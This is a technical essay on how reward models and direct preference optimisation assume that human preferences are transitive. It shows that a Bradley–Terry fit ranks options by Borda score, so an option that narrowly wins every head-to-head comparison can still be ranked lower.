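| p(A,B) | p(B,C) | p(A,C) | Fixed strict order | Weak transitivity | Random strict orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.692 | No | Yes | Yes |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.6 | No | Yes | No |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | No | No | Yes |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | No | No | No |

The fourth row shows the coffee drinker's choices, with A, B and C as the cups with 9, 8 and 7 grams. Random strict orders can reproduce her choices if she ranks the 8-gram cup above both others half the time and below both the rest of the time.

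The second row follows the Bradley–Terry model, which satisfies both conditions. Each draw of the model's random errors puts the perceived scores in a strict order, and a new draw can change that order. Moderate transitivity also guarantees the triangle inequality. If p(A,C) is at least the smaller of p(A,B) and p(B,C), it is at least their sum minus 1, because the larger of the two can't exceed 1. So if three choice probabilities satisfy weak transitivity but random strict orders can't produce them, they must violate moderate transitivity.

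For up to five options, the triangle inequality is also sufficient. If it holds for every set of three, some distribution over strict orders produces the choice probabilities. Five options require 20 inequalities. With six options, other kinds of inequality are needed too, and the companion paper gives a total of 910 for six options, 87,472 for seven and at least 488 million for eight. Weak transitivity is still a condition on three options at a time, however many there are.

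The companion paper recommends abandoning weak transitivity as a model of an individual's transitive preferences, because a person can violate it while having a transitive ranking on every occasion and because it treats probabilities of 0.51 and 0.99 alike. *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference* (Birnbaum, 2011) contrasts random strict orders with an approach that Birnbaum and a colleague used in 2007, in which a person has a true set of preferences within each block of trials and random errors explain the variation. The two approaches differ in whether they treat a reversed choice as a change of mind or a mistake, and choice probabilities alone often fit both explanations.

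The objection to weak transitivity matters less for a reward model. The professor's choices may be rational, but if the majorities form a cycle, giving each meeting place a single score can't reproduce those majorities. Conversely, scores of 3, 2 and 1 pick the majority winner in every pair when the probabilities are 0.9, 0.9 and 0.6, even though random strict orders can't explain those choices. Checking whether a person is rational therefore requires a different test from checking whether scores exist. *Benchmarking Large Language Model Rationality Using Measurement Axioms* (Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober, 2026) applies both tests to the choices that 20 language models make between gambles.

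### Sorting and ranking

Ranking options in a strict total order takes few comparisons. If a person picks A over B and B over C, she must also prefer A to C, so nobody has to ask. Merge sort, which sorts two halves of a list and then combines them, can rank 100 options with at most 573 comparisons, out of 4,950 possible pairs. No comparison needs repeating, because the first answer is always right.

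If only weak transitivity holds, the same method fails when each answer is accepted as correct. If the better option wins each comparison with probability 0.6, 40% of the answers are wrong, and a wrong answer early on can misplace many options. Repeating each comparison 101 times and taking the majority answer reduces the error rate to about 2%, which still leaves about a dozen mistakes in 573 comparisons. To keep the chance of any mistake below 5%, the method needs about 360 repetitions of each comparison, or more than 200,000 judgements in total. If the probability is 0.51 instead of 0.6, it needs roughly a hundred times as many judgements.

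Even then, the ranking is only probably right. *On Sample Complexity Upper and Lower Bounds for Exact Ranking* (2019) defines the task as finding the true ranking with probability at least 1 − δ, where δ is a chosen risk of error. It assumes that comparisons are independent and that one option ranks above another exactly when it wins more than half the time. These assumptions, which the paper calls minimal, exclude ties because no number of comparisons could settle the order of two options that each win half the time.

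Stronger assumptions reduce the number of comparisons needed. *Maximum Selection and Ranking under Noisy Comparisons* (2017) reviews earlier results on this. With no restrictions on the choice probabilities, the number of comparisons needed to find the best option grows with the square of the number of options. With strong transitivity and a limit on how margins add up along a chain, an algorithm can find an approximately best option using a number of comparisons that grows only slightly faster than the number of options.

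Weak transitivity also doesn't help much with estimating the probabilities themselves. *Stochastically Transitive Models for Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) shows that under strong transitivity, the error in the estimates shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/n, where n is the number of options. Under moderate or weak transitivity, the worst-case error stays above a constant however many options there are.

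Confirming that weak transitivity holds also requires repeated comparisons. Toyoda's null hypothesis is that it fails, and he rejects this only if the data are much more probable without that restriction. Suppose a person judges three pairs once each and picks A over B, B over C and A over C. If the probability of each choice is 1, her answers have probability 1. But if p(A,C) is 1/2 and the other two are 1, weak transitivity fails and her answers still have probability 1/2. The ratio of these two probabilities is only 2, and Toyoda's test requires about 8.3 for a 5% error rate. His simulations use between 100 and 900 comparisons of each pair, which for 15 options means up to 94,500 comparisons.

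With people, researchers have to estimate the probability of each choice from repeated answers, and they often put unrelated questions between the repeats so that participants don't answer from memory. Song and colleagues avoid this repetition because a language model's output gives the probabilities directly.

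## How the method of Christiano et al. depends on weak transitivity

The method in Christiano et al. (2017) gives every piece of behaviour a single number, and such numbers can match the majority winner of every pair only if weak transitivity holds. Christiano and colleagues never mention transitivity in the main text of their paper, but the assumption enters through the formula that links the numbers to people's choices. The method also relies on stronger assumptions about how often people choose each option, how rewards add up over time, and what the gaps between the numbers mean.

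### The algorithm step by step

The three parts of RLHF run at the same time. While a policy learns to control a simulated robot or play an Atari game, people compare short video clips of its behaviour, and the researchers keep refitting the reward model as new comparisons arrive.

The person compares two clips, each one to two seconds long. If she chooses one as better, the researchers give it a weight of 1 and the other a weight of 0. If she calls them equally good, each gets 1/2. If she says she can't compare them, the researchers discard the pair.

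The reward model returns a reward for each time step. A clip has 25 steps on Atari and between 15 and 60 on the robots. Let R(A) be the sum of the predicted rewards over all the steps of clip A. Equation 1 in the paper is then

p(A,B) = exp(R(A)) / (exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))).

This is the Bradley–Terry model with R(A) and R(B) as the scores.

The researchers fit the reward model by minimising the cross-entropy loss, which is large when the model gave a low probability to the answer the person chose. For one comparison with weights w(A) and w(B), the loss is

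−w(A) log p(A,B) − w(B) log p(B,A).

If the predicted probability that the person prefers A is 0.6, the loss is 0.51 when she chose A and 0.92 when she chose B. If she called the clips equal, the loss is 0.71, and it would reach its minimum of 0.69 if the two scores were the same. Training on an "equal" answer therefore moves the two scores closer together.

Early experiments led the researchers to change this basic scheme. They usually train three reward models instead of one, each on a different random resample of the comparisons, then rescale each model's rewards and average them. Averaging gives each clip a single number, so the combined ranking can't contain a cycle. A majority vote among the models could produce one. If one model ranked the clips A, B, C, another B, C, A, and the third C, A, B, the vote would put A above B, B above C, and C above A.

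They also assume that people answer at random 10% of the time. A random answer favours A half the time, so if L is the logistic value from Equation 1, the predicted probability becomes

p(A,B) = 0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × L = 0.05 + 0.9L.

| Gap R(A) − R(B) | L | 0.05 + 0.9L |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.405 | 0.6 | 0.59 |
| 2.197 | 0.9 | 0.86 |
| 4.595 | 0.99 | 0.941 |
| Very large | Nearly 1 | Nearly 0.95 |

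This adjustment keeps the order, because the new probability is above 1/2 exactly when L is, and L is above 1/2 exactly when A has the higher total. The new probability still increases with the gap between the totals, so strong transitivity holds too, but the probabilities no longer fit the Bradley–Terry model. If p(A,B) and p(B,C) are both 0.9, Bradley–Terry gives 0.988 for p(A,C), and the adjusted formula gives 0.947.

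Christiano and colleagues made the adjustment because people sometimes make mistakes no matter how much two clips differ. It also limits the loss from a careless answer. Under Equation 1 alone, the loss from an answer that contradicts the scores grows without limit as the gap between the scores widens. With the adjustment, it can't exceed −log 0.05, or about 3.

### Where transitivity enters

The paper comes closest to stating the assumption of weak transitivity when it defines what it means for a reward function to generate a person's preferences. The definition requires that she prefer one clip to another whenever the first has a higher total reward. If no two clips have the same total, her preferences can't form a cycle, because if clip A has a higher total than B, and B has a higher total than C, then A has a higher total than C. Christiano and colleagues use the definition for tasks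 with a known reward function, where they can measure how well the policy performs. They don't claim that people's preferences satisfy it in general.

Equation 1 is less strict because it allows the person to sometimes choose the clip with the lower total. But p(A,B) is still at least 1/2 exactly when R(A) is at least R(B), so the majority relation is transitive.

Later work states the assumption more explicitly. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) lists transitivity as one of the Bradley–Terry model's two key assumptions, along with the assumption that only differences in reward matter, and adds that human preferences violate both in practice. It defines transitivity as the condition that people who prefer A to B, and also B to C, will choose A over C "with high probability". But that probability isn't always high under the model. If A is preferred to B 60% of the time, and B to C 60%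 of the time, then A is preferred to C only about 69% of the time.

### Pairs that people can't compare

Weak transitivity requires a choice probability for every pair of clips. When a person can't compare two clips and declines to choose, that pair has no choice probability. The reward model still scores both clips, by generalising from other clips, and so ranks them.

Discarding these pairs is still better than recording them as equal. The child in the earlier example preferred a bicycle with a bell to one without, but couldn't choose between either bicycle and a pony. If we record both comparisons with the pony as ties, the three answers violate weak transitivity. If we discard them, scores can easily match the one comparison left, but the data then don't show where the pony ranks.

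The contractors who judged the clips had instructions for some of these cases. In the pendulum task, they were to prefer a visible pendulum that hadn't fallen to one that was off the screen. On Atari, they were to treat a clip that started after the player had died as average play.

### One number behind each choice

Equation 1 has to reproduce how often each clip wins, and weak transitivity doesn't guarantee that it can. The scores may still rank the clips correctly when the equation doesn't fit these frequencies, and the next section describes when that happens.

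Even a careful person following instructions can violate weak transitivity itself. For Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, the contractors' first priority was how far the robot's centre moved to the right. If two robots were "roughly tied" on this, the higher centre won. Suppose a contractor treats differences of up to 1 unit of distance as rough ties and sees these three clips:

| Clip | Distance to the right | Height of centre |
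|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 2 |
| C | 1 | 3 |

She prefers B to A and C to B because of the height, but A to C because of the distance. If she always applies the rule the same way, the cycle is in her choice probabilities and not just in individual answers. Christiano and colleagues report no such cycles, and their contractors may not have applied the tiebreaker so mechanically. But the rule, though sensible, doesn't guarantee transitive choices.

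### Rewards that add up over time

Weak transitivity applies only to whole clips, but Equation 1 also makes a clip's score the sum of the rewards for its steps.

Suppose a person wants the robot to hop. She prefers a clip in which it spends half the time on the ground and half in the air to one in which it stays on the ground or one in which it stays in the air. Her ranking is transitive. But if the reward for a step depends only on whether the robot is on the ground, the mixed clip's total is halfway between the other two and can't be the highest. The reward has to depend on something else in the individual steps, such as the robot's speed, that separates hopping from standing. Christiano and colleagues mention an alternative, a recurrent network whose reward can depend on the whole sequence.

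Sums of rewards can represent more than this example suggests. In the Reacher task, a robot arm must stay close to a target, and the instructions rank staying at a middling distance throughout above being near for a while and then far away. A reward equal to minus the squared distance produces this ranking. Two steps at distance 3 add up to −18, while one step at distance 1 and one at distance 5 add up to −26.

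Additivity also extends judgements about two seconds of behaviour to whole episodes, but it doesn't determine how episodes of different lengths compare. Adding 1 to the reward for every step wouldn't change any prediction about clips of equal length, but it would make long episodes look better than short ones. This didn't affect the 2017 experiments because the researchers had removed episodes of variable length. They did so because the way an episode ends can reveal information about the goal.

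### Expected totals

The outcomes of the policy's actions are uncertain, so it maximises the expected total reward. This means that the sizes of the gaps between scores matter as well as their order. Suppose the policy can either produce clip B for certain or take a gamble that leads to A or C with equal probability. If the scores of A, B and C are 3, 2 and 1, the two options are equally good. If the scores are 300, 2 and 1, the gamble is far better. Weak transitivity gives no reason to choose one set of scores over the other.

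The Bradley–Terry model determines the gaps between scores from how reliably people choose one option over another, which isn't the same as how much better it is. Suppose that 99% of people prefer an answer to a copy of it with a spelling mistake, and 60% prefer its content to that of a rival answer. The gaps are 4.6 and 0.405. If a spelling mistake lowers any answer's score by the same amount, a policy that maximises the expected score would give up the better content to avoid a spelling mistake whenever the risk of one was above about 9%. People might not make that trade, and we can't tell from their comparisons because none of them involved a risk. In von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, by contrast, the sizes of the gaps come from choices between gambles.

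Rescaling the rewards, as the 2017 method does, doesn't help because it leaves the ratio between any two gaps unchanged. The problem doesn't arise in some uses of a reward model. Sun and colleagues note that the correct order is enough for optimisation by sampling, such as when a developer generates several answers and keeps the highest-scoring one.

### Why a fitted model can't reveal a cycle

The fitted reward model predicts transitive preferences whatever answers it was trained on, because it compares clips by their total predicted reward. If people's choice probabilities form a cycle, training still produces scores that fit the answers as well as any scores can. Someone would have to examine the model's errors to discover the problem.

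For each reward model, Christiano and colleagues set aside a fraction of 1/e, or about 37%, of the comparisons and adjusted the training so that the loss on these stayed between 1.1 and 1.5 times the loss on the rest. This prevents the model from memorising its data, but it doesn't test transitivity, because careless answers, disagreement between contractors and a shortage of data raise the loss just as cycles do. To tell a cycle apart from these, a researcher would need repeated comparisons of all three pairs in a set of three clips.

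The 2017 data probably contained few cycles, because the method keeps drawing new pairs of clips from the policy's behaviour, so two comparisons rarely share a clip. If no clip appears twice, the answers can't contain a cycle, and some ranking of the clips agrees with every answer. This holds even if comparing the same clips repeatedly would have revealed many cycles.

### The 2017 experiments

The experiments tested whether a policy could learn a task without access to its reward function. Contractors read a short description of the task and judged several hundred to several thousand pairs of clips, at three to five seconds each. For comparison, the researchers also used a synthetic labeller with access to the true reward. It always chose the clip with the higher reward and recorded a tie when the rewards were equal.

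On eight simulated robotics tasks, policies trained on 700 labels nearly matched policies trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, they did slightly better than the true-reward policies, perhaps because the learned reward gave credit for behaviour that usually leads to success. Human labels were 50% to 100% as efficient as synthetic ones, depending on the task. On the Ant task, however, human labels worked better than synthetic ones because the labellers were told to prefer a robot that was standing upright.

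Seven Atari games were harder. The researchers collected 5,500 human labels for each, and on most games the results were similar to or slightly worse than those from the same number of synthetic labels. Often they were about as good as those from 40% fewer synthetic labels. On Qbert, the policy trained on human labels never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. On Enduro, a racing game, the policy trained on human labels did better than one trained on the true reward with the same kind of algorithm, because people rewarded any progress towards passing other cars.

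The synthetic labeller is transitive by construction, since it ranks clips by their total reward. Its results show that the method works when the assumption holds. Only the runs with human labels give evidence about whether people satisfy the assumption, and that evidence is indirect. Christiano and colleagues suggest three reasons why human labels were less efficient than synthetic ones on Atari: mistakes, inconsistency between contractors working on the same run, and uneven timing of the labels. Cycles could be part of the first two, but nobody measured them separately. The successful runs don't rule out cycles either, because a policy can learn to run to the right even if some comparisons between similar clips are circular.

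The human evidence is also limited. Each result comes from a single run, and one of the researchers provided the labels for two of the robotics tasks. Most of the tasks had a simple goal, such as moving to the right as fast as possible, which makes cycles unlikely. The researchers also taught Hopper to do backflips with 900 comparisons in under an hour. Backflips had no reward function, but the researchers supplied those labels themselves and had a clear idea of what they wanted.

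*Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, a 2018 follow-up by Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, looked more closely at where human labels go wrong. It used the same formula on nine games and plotted the learned reward against the true one. On Montezuma's Revenge, the human labels produced a poor reward model, partly because the annotator penalised deaths and the game's score doesn't. The paper lists four possible causes of bad performance: the reward model fits the data badly, the policy fails to maximise the learned reward, people mislabel clips, or the game's reward differs from "the human's reward function". The last cause assumes that the human has a reward function, and the list doesn't separately include the possibility that no reward function can represent a person's choices.

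### Comparisons within one prompt

The method depends less on transitivity for language models than for robots. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI used it to train InstructGPT, an early example. The reward model reads a prompt and a response and gives the whole response one score. The policy receives that score, minus a penalty for drifting from the model it started as, and the episode ends. The score therefore does not have to be a sum of rewards for parts of the response.

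With language models, people also compare only responses to the same prompt, so weak transitivity has to hold only among the responses to each prompt. For example, it has to hold among the possible answers to a question about vaccines and among the possible poems about a goldfish, but nobody has to judge whether an answer is better than a poem. In the 2017 method, the clips generally started from different states, and the reward model had to place all of them on one scale.

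If we add 5 to the score of every answer about vaccines and leave the scores of poems unchanged, no predicted choice changes. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that the best policy doesn't change either, provided the training penalises the policy for drifting from a reference policy. Group relative policy optimisation, a common training algorithm, also removes any such constant. It samples several responses to one prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline (*IRPM*, 2026).

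Within a prompt, however, the assumption still covers every response the policy might write, not just those that people compared.

### Rankings of several responses

Ouyang and colleagues collected comparisons faster by showing each labeller four to nine responses to a prompt. The labeller rated each response from 1 to 7, then ranked them all from best to worst. Ranking four responses yields six comparisons, and ranking nine yields 36.

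This interface requires each labeller to rank the responses. If she places A above B and B above C, she has also placed A above C, whether or not she would have chosen A in a direct comparison. If she instead judged nine responses two at a time, her answers could form any of about 69 billion patterns. Only about one in 190,000 of those is a strict ranking, and the interface excludes the rest, all of which contain cycles. The absence of cycles in these rankings is therefore no evidence that people's pairwise choices are transitive.

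The choice probabilities can still form a cycle if the ranking varies between occasions or labellers. The probabilities then come from strict orders drawn at random, as in Regenwetter and colleagues' model, so they must satisfy the triangle inequality but can violate weak transitivity. The labellers who produced the training data did rank responses differently, agreeing with one another 72.6% of the time.

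Comparisons from one ranking aren't independent. When the researchers shuffled them into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass, so they kept each prompt's comparisons together and averaged the loss over them. Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), explains that without this averaging, prompts with more responses would dominate the training. A ranking of nine responses would count six times as much as a ranking of four.

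The labelling screen encouraged labellers to tie responses of similar quality, but the researchers dropped tied pairs before training. In the 2017 method, an "equal" answer moved the two scores closer together. Here it has no direct effect, so the two scores depend on how each response compares with the others.

Lambert contrasts two other interfaces. Chatbot Arena uses a five-point scale with "tie" in the middle, while the eight-point scale used for early versions of Claude had no middle and so forced a choice. Both collect comparisons one pair at a time, and a person's answers could form a cycle if she saw all three pairs.

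### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. It still assumes transitivity, because Rafailov and colleagues derive DPO from the Bradley–Terry model.

They start from the usual goal of RLHF, which is to maximise the expected reward minus a penalty. The penalty is a constant β times a measure of how far the policy has moved from a reference model, usually the language model before this stage of training. For any reward function r, the best policy π is

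π(A) = π_ref(A) × exp(r(A)/β) / Z,

where π(A) is the probability that the policy gives response A to the prompt, π_ref(A) is the same probability for the reference model, and Z is a number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(A) = β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)) + β log Z.

Z requires a sum over all possible responses, which is too expensive to compute. But it is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract r(B) from r(A). The Bradley–Terry model then becomes

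p(A,B) = 1 / (1 + exp(u(B) − u(A))), with u(A) = β log(π(A)/π_ref(A)).

Developers can now adjust the language model directly until this formula assigns the recorded choices the highest possible probability. Each response still has one score, u, which measures how much more likely the response has become since training began.

The scores therefore rule out cycles, as before. To match a cycle, training would have to make A more likely relative to B, B relative to C, and C relative to A. The three relative changes always multiply to 1, so they can't all be greater than 1. *ContraSolver* (2024) similarly notes that DPO implies a complete ordering of the responses to a prompt.

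The derivation also shows how the gaps between scores affect a language model's behaviour. If people prefer A to B 60% of the time and β is 0.1, the best policy multiplies the odds of A against B by exp(0.405/0.1), or about 58. With a β of 0.02, the value Ouyang and colleagues used for reinforcement learning, the factor would be over 600 million if training reached the optimum. As β shrinks, a narrow majority becomes a near-certainty, and the order of the scores increasingly determines what the model writes.

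Rafailov and colleagues also derive a version of DPO for rankings from the Plackett–Luce model, in which a person picks the best response first, then the best of those left, and so on. This model also gives each response one score. In their experiments, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, DPO matched or beat the usual form of RLHF on summaries and single-turn dialogue. The experiments didn't test whether the labels were transitive.

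### Bradley–Terry reward models in 2026

Bradley–Terry reward models are still standard in published work, though they have a growing rival. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (April 2026) describes the standard recipe as a language model trained with a Bradley–Terry loss on its output at the end of the response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (October 2026) also calls this design standard. Neither paper reports how many developers use it, and Lambert notes that outsiders can't see what commercial laboratories do.

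*Rufus-Air* (2026), an open training recipe from September, takes its rewards from a ready-made Bradley–Terry model with 8 billion parameters. According to the paper, the scores are unbounded and noisy, so a higher score doesn't always mean a better response.

The alternative to a Bradley–Terry reward model is a generative one, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it judges. NVIDIA's recipes show a shift towards generative models. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) trained a Bradley–Terry model on human comparisons, and its successor, *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), uses a generative one. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) gives the reason that several studies had found generative reward models generalise better, which makes it harder for the policy to exploit their mistakes.

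Benchmark results are less one-sided. *Long-form RewardBench* (2026) found that models that only output a score did better overall, while generative models did better on reasoning. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reproduces DeepSeek's figures for two DeepSeek reward models, each with 27 billion parameters. The generative model averaged 69.9 on four benchmarks and the Bradley–Terry model 68.6. Without the benchmark known to overlap with training data, the averages were 64.5 and 64.3.

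A generative reward model doesn't have to be transitive. The one in *Nemotron-Cascade 2* takes two responses together as input, so its evaluation of A may depend on whether A is paired with B or with C, and its comparisons can form a cycle. But it also scores each response, and the recipe aggregates these scores into a single reward per response, which is used to train the policy. Christiano has proposed a way of training on comparisons that doesn't require them to be transitive, but the recipes above still use scores.

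## What the fitted reward model returns when only weak transitivity holds

When weak transitivity holds, some set of scores ranks every pair of options the way the majority does, but fitting the Bradley–Terry model doesn't always produce such scores. If people compare all pairs equally often, the fitted scores rank the options by Borda score, which is the sum of an option's choice probabilities against all the others. An option that the majority prefers to every other one can then rank second or much lower.

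### From the loss to the Borda score

Suppose people compare every pair of options the same large number of times, and training can give each option any score. Let q(A,B) be the probability that the fitted model gives to A beating B, while p(A,B) is still the true choice probability. The average loss on this pair is

−p(A,B) log q(A,B) − p(B,A) log q(B,A).

If A's score rises slightly, this loss changes at the rate q(A,B) − p(A,B). A higher score for A therefore reduces the loss on pairs where the model underestimates A, and increases it on pairs where the model overestimates A. At the minimum these effects cancel out, so

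q(A,B) + q(A,C) + … = p(A,B) + p(A,C) + …,

with one term on each side for every other option. The right-hand side is A's Borda score. So the fitted model predicts the right total of wins for each option, even if it is wrong about every single pair.

An item's fitted and observed win totals also match when some pairs are compared more often than others, as long as the fit weights each pair by its number of comparisons. In Bradley's taste test, the first variant won about 66 of its 251 comparisons. Its fitted win probability is off by three or four percentage points against each of its three opponents, but the fitted wins still add up to about 66.

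With equal numbers of comparisons, the win totals determine the order of the scores. If A has a higher score than B, the model gives A a better chance than B against each of the other options, and a better than even chance against B. So A's predicted total and Borda score are both higher than B's. If the scores are equal, the totals are equal too.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) proves this result for reward models, and *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) derives it much as above. The first paper also covers cases in which the loss has no minimum. If A always wins, for example, widening the gap between A's score and the others always lowers the loss. The paper adds a small penalty on the squared scores to stop them from growing without limit. An option's observed total then equals its predicted total plus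 a multiple of its score. That sum still rises with the score, so the scores rank the options in the same order as the observed totals.

The same argument applies when a developer draws both responses in each comparison independently from the same language model, even if the model writes some responses more often than others and the comparisons are therefore spread unevenly over pairs. The fitted scores then rank each response by how often people would prefer it to a fresh draw from that model, counting a draw of the same response as half a win.

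The exact match between totals depends on the logistic formula. Christiano and colleagues allow for 10% random answers, which gives the pairs unequal weights in the equation, so the totals match only approximately.

### An option that wins every pair and comes second

Suppose people choose between three answers with these probabilities:

| Pair | True probability | Fitted probability |
|---|---|---|
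| A against B | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| A against C | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| B against C | 0.99 | 0.81 |

Weak transitivity holds, with A first, B second and C third. Moderate transitivity holds too, because p(A,C) equals the smaller of the other two probabilities. But the Borda scores are 1.02 for A, 1.48 for B and 0.50 for C, so the reward model scores B 0.69 above A, and A 0.78 above C. It predicts that people will prefer B to A two thirds of the time, but they prefer A slightly more often.

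More data wouldn't help, because these scores are already the best fit to an unlimited number of comparisons. The formula can't represent an option that narrowly beats both a strong opponent and a weak one. If A is about equal to B, and B is far above C, the formula requires A to be far above C as well. Moving A down towards C reduces the error on A and C by more than it increases the error on A and B.

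Less extreme probabilities can also put B above A. With 0.58, 0.58 and 0.80 in the same places, the Borda scores are 1.16 for A and 1.22 for B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) gives an example in which five people rank three colours. Two rank red first, then green, then blue, and the other three rank blue first, then red, then green. Blue beats each of the other colours by three votes to two, but red beats green by five to none. Red therefore has seven wins and blue has six, so a reward model fitted to these votes would favour red.

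Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022), in *On the Limitations of the Elo, Real-World Games are Transitive, not Additive*, found the same problem in Elo scores, which chess organisers use to rate players. Elo scores follow the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale, and Bertrand and colleagues compute them by minimising the same loss over all pairs. In their three-player example, the first player beats each of the others with probability γ, and the second beats the third with probability δ. Both probabilities are above 1/2, so every such game satisfies both weak and moderate transitivity. Bertrand and colleagues plot the values of γ and δ for which Elo rates the second player above the first.

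By the Borda result, the second player gets the top rating whenever its total, 1 − γ + δ, exceeds the first player's total, 2γ. This happens when γ is less than (1 + δ)/3. If δ is 0.99, for example, any γ below 0.663 is enough. If all values of γ and δ between 1/2 and 1 are equally likely, the second player gets the top rating in one game in six.

The family is somewhat unfavourable to the fit because the first player beats both opponents by the same margin. If all sets of three probabilities that satisfy weak transitivity are equally likely, the Borda ranking puts the wrong option first in 1/12 of cases, swaps the last two options in another 1/12, and is correct in the remaining 5/6.

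With more options, the winner can fall further. Suppose that, out of 100 responses, people prefer A to each of the others 51% of the time, and that the other 99 have an order in which each response beats every later one 99% of the time. A's Borda score is 50.49, which puts it 49th. The winner can't fall below the average, though, because an option that wins more than half of its comparisons with each of the others has a Borda score above half the number of opponents, which is the average score.

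A's position relative to B can also depend on which other responses are in the data. If p(A,B) and p(A,C) are 0.6 and p(B,C) is 0.7, A has a Borda score of 1.2 and B has 1.1. If the data contain three nearly identical versions of C instead of one, A's score is 2.4 and B's is 2.5, so B moves ahead even though people still prefer A to B at the same rate. *Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) points out that clones can shift Elo ratings in the same way. For a reward model, this means a language model that often writes a certain kind of bad answer can affect which of two good answers gets the higher reward.

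Bertrand and colleagues solve this by giving each player a second number. In their disc model, p(A,B) is the logistic function of u(A)v(B) − v(A)u(B). If every v is positive, the ratio u/v gives the ranking, and v determines how decisive a player's games are. In the first example, setting u to 0, −1 and −1 and v to 0.04, 5 and 0.405 for A, B and C respectively reproduces all three probabilities. The ratios are then 0, −0.2 and −2.47, so A ranks first. On data from real games, the method predicted the results of new matchups better than Elo did.

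### Why strong transitivity is enough

In the first example, strong transitivity would require p(A,C) to be at least 0.99. Whenever strong transitivity holds, the Borda ranking agrees with the majority relation.

To prove this, suppose that p(A,B) is at least 1/2, and let X be any third option. Then A does at least as well as B against X:

- If B stands at or above X, then A, B and X form a chain. Strong transitivity makes p(A,X) at least as large as p(B,X).
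- If X stands strictly above B but not above A, then p(A,X) is at least 1/2 and p(B,X) is less.
- If X stands strictly above both, then X, A and B form a chain. Strong transitivity makes p(X,B) at least as large as p(X,A), so p(A,X) is at least as large as p(B,X).

A's total over all the third options is at least as large as B's. A also wins the larger share of the comparisons between the two, unless they tie. So A has the higher Borda score if it beats B, and the same score if they tie. The proof compares A and B against each opponent separately, so it also works when some responses appear in the data more often than others, as long as the developer draws the two responses in each comparison independently.

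Strong transitivity is sufficient but not necessary. In *A Statistical Convergence Perspective of Algorithms for Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Data*, Rajkumar and Agarwal (2014) looked for weaker assumptions under which ranking methods converge to an optimal ranking as random comparisons accumulate. They prove that both the Borda count and the Bradley–Terry fit do so under a "low-noise" condition that is strictly more general than the Bradley–Terry model. When every pair is compared equally often, the two results are equivalent because both methods produce the same ranking. That ranking agrees with the majorities exactly when the majority winner of every pair also has the higher Borda score.

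*Simple, Robust and Optimal Ranking from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015) describes the low-noise condition as a minimum margin, under which the higher-ranked option must win each comparison with probability at least 1/2 + γ for some positive γ. A small margin doesn't guarantee the right order, since the first example has a margin of 0.01 and still comes out in the wrong order. If we know only the margin, the right order of n options is guaranteed only when the better option in every pair wins more than (n − 1)/n of the time, which is 67% for three options, 90% for ten and 99% for a hundred.

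These results limit the argument that a reward model only needs to get the order right. Sun and colleagues call this goal order consistency and show that the Bradley–Terry model achieves it, assuming that each judgement reflects a fixed score plus a random error of the kind described earlier. Strong transitivity holds under that assumption. The first example also has a correct order, but its judgements don't come from such scores, and the fitted model gets the order wrong.

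Sun and colleagues recommend order consistency partly because it allows other training methods, including ordinary binary classifiers, but changing the method wouldn't necessarily help here. A classifier that takes one response at a time and predicts whether the annotator chose it will learn the response's share of wins. With equal numbers of comparisons, this share is 0.51 for A, 0.74 for B and 0.25 for C, so the classifier also ranks B first.

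### Two ways to read the result

On one reading, the reward model is wrong about the majority preference. Most people choose A over B and most choose A over C, so a developer who trains a chatbot to write B has chosen an answer that most people would reject in favor of A. On the other reading, 51% is barely a preference, whereas 99% is nearly unanimous. B loses to A only narrowly and does far better than A against C, so B is the best answer to give if people will compare the chatbot's answer with a randomly chosen alternative.

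*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes the advantages of each view. The Borda count tends to favour options with broad support and to smooth over sharp disagreements, which may be one reason trained models can feel like "the safe average". It can also fail to select an option that beats every other option head-to-head.

Which reading is better depends on how much people gain or lose from each answer, and their choices don't reveal this. Suppose B is worth 2 to every reader, and C is worth 1 to 99% of readers and 3 to the rest. Here are two possible sets of values for A:

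| Value of A to 51% of readers | Value of A to the other 49% | Average value of A |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 5.1 |
| 4 | −10 | −2.9 |

Both rows produce the same choice probabilities as the first example, since 51% of readers prefer A to both alternatives and the other 49% prefer both alternatives to A. On average, B is worth 2 and C about 1, so A is the best of the three answers in the first row and the worst in the second.

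Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method that uses only comparisons, however many, can always rank options by their average value. They also prove that the fit can get this ranking wrong even when the majority gets every pair right, as in the first row. The fit recovers the ranking when people's values vary around the average in the same way for every option, independently of one another. That condition fails here because people's values vary much more for A than for B.

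Their paper calls the cause hidden context, meaning anything that affects a person's choice but isn't an input to the reward model, such as who is judging, what day it is, or which instructions the judge is following. They give the example of a chatbot that helps students apply to college. Most of its users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. The reward model learns that students don't want this information, although it matters a great deal to the few who need it. Here the majority and the Borda count agree, but both conflict with average value.

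The Borda count has this effect because it replaces an option's value with its rank. An answer that someone finds life-changing gets the same credit as one she finds only slightly better than the alternatives. Siththaranjan and colleagues don't think this is always bad, since a system that catered to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

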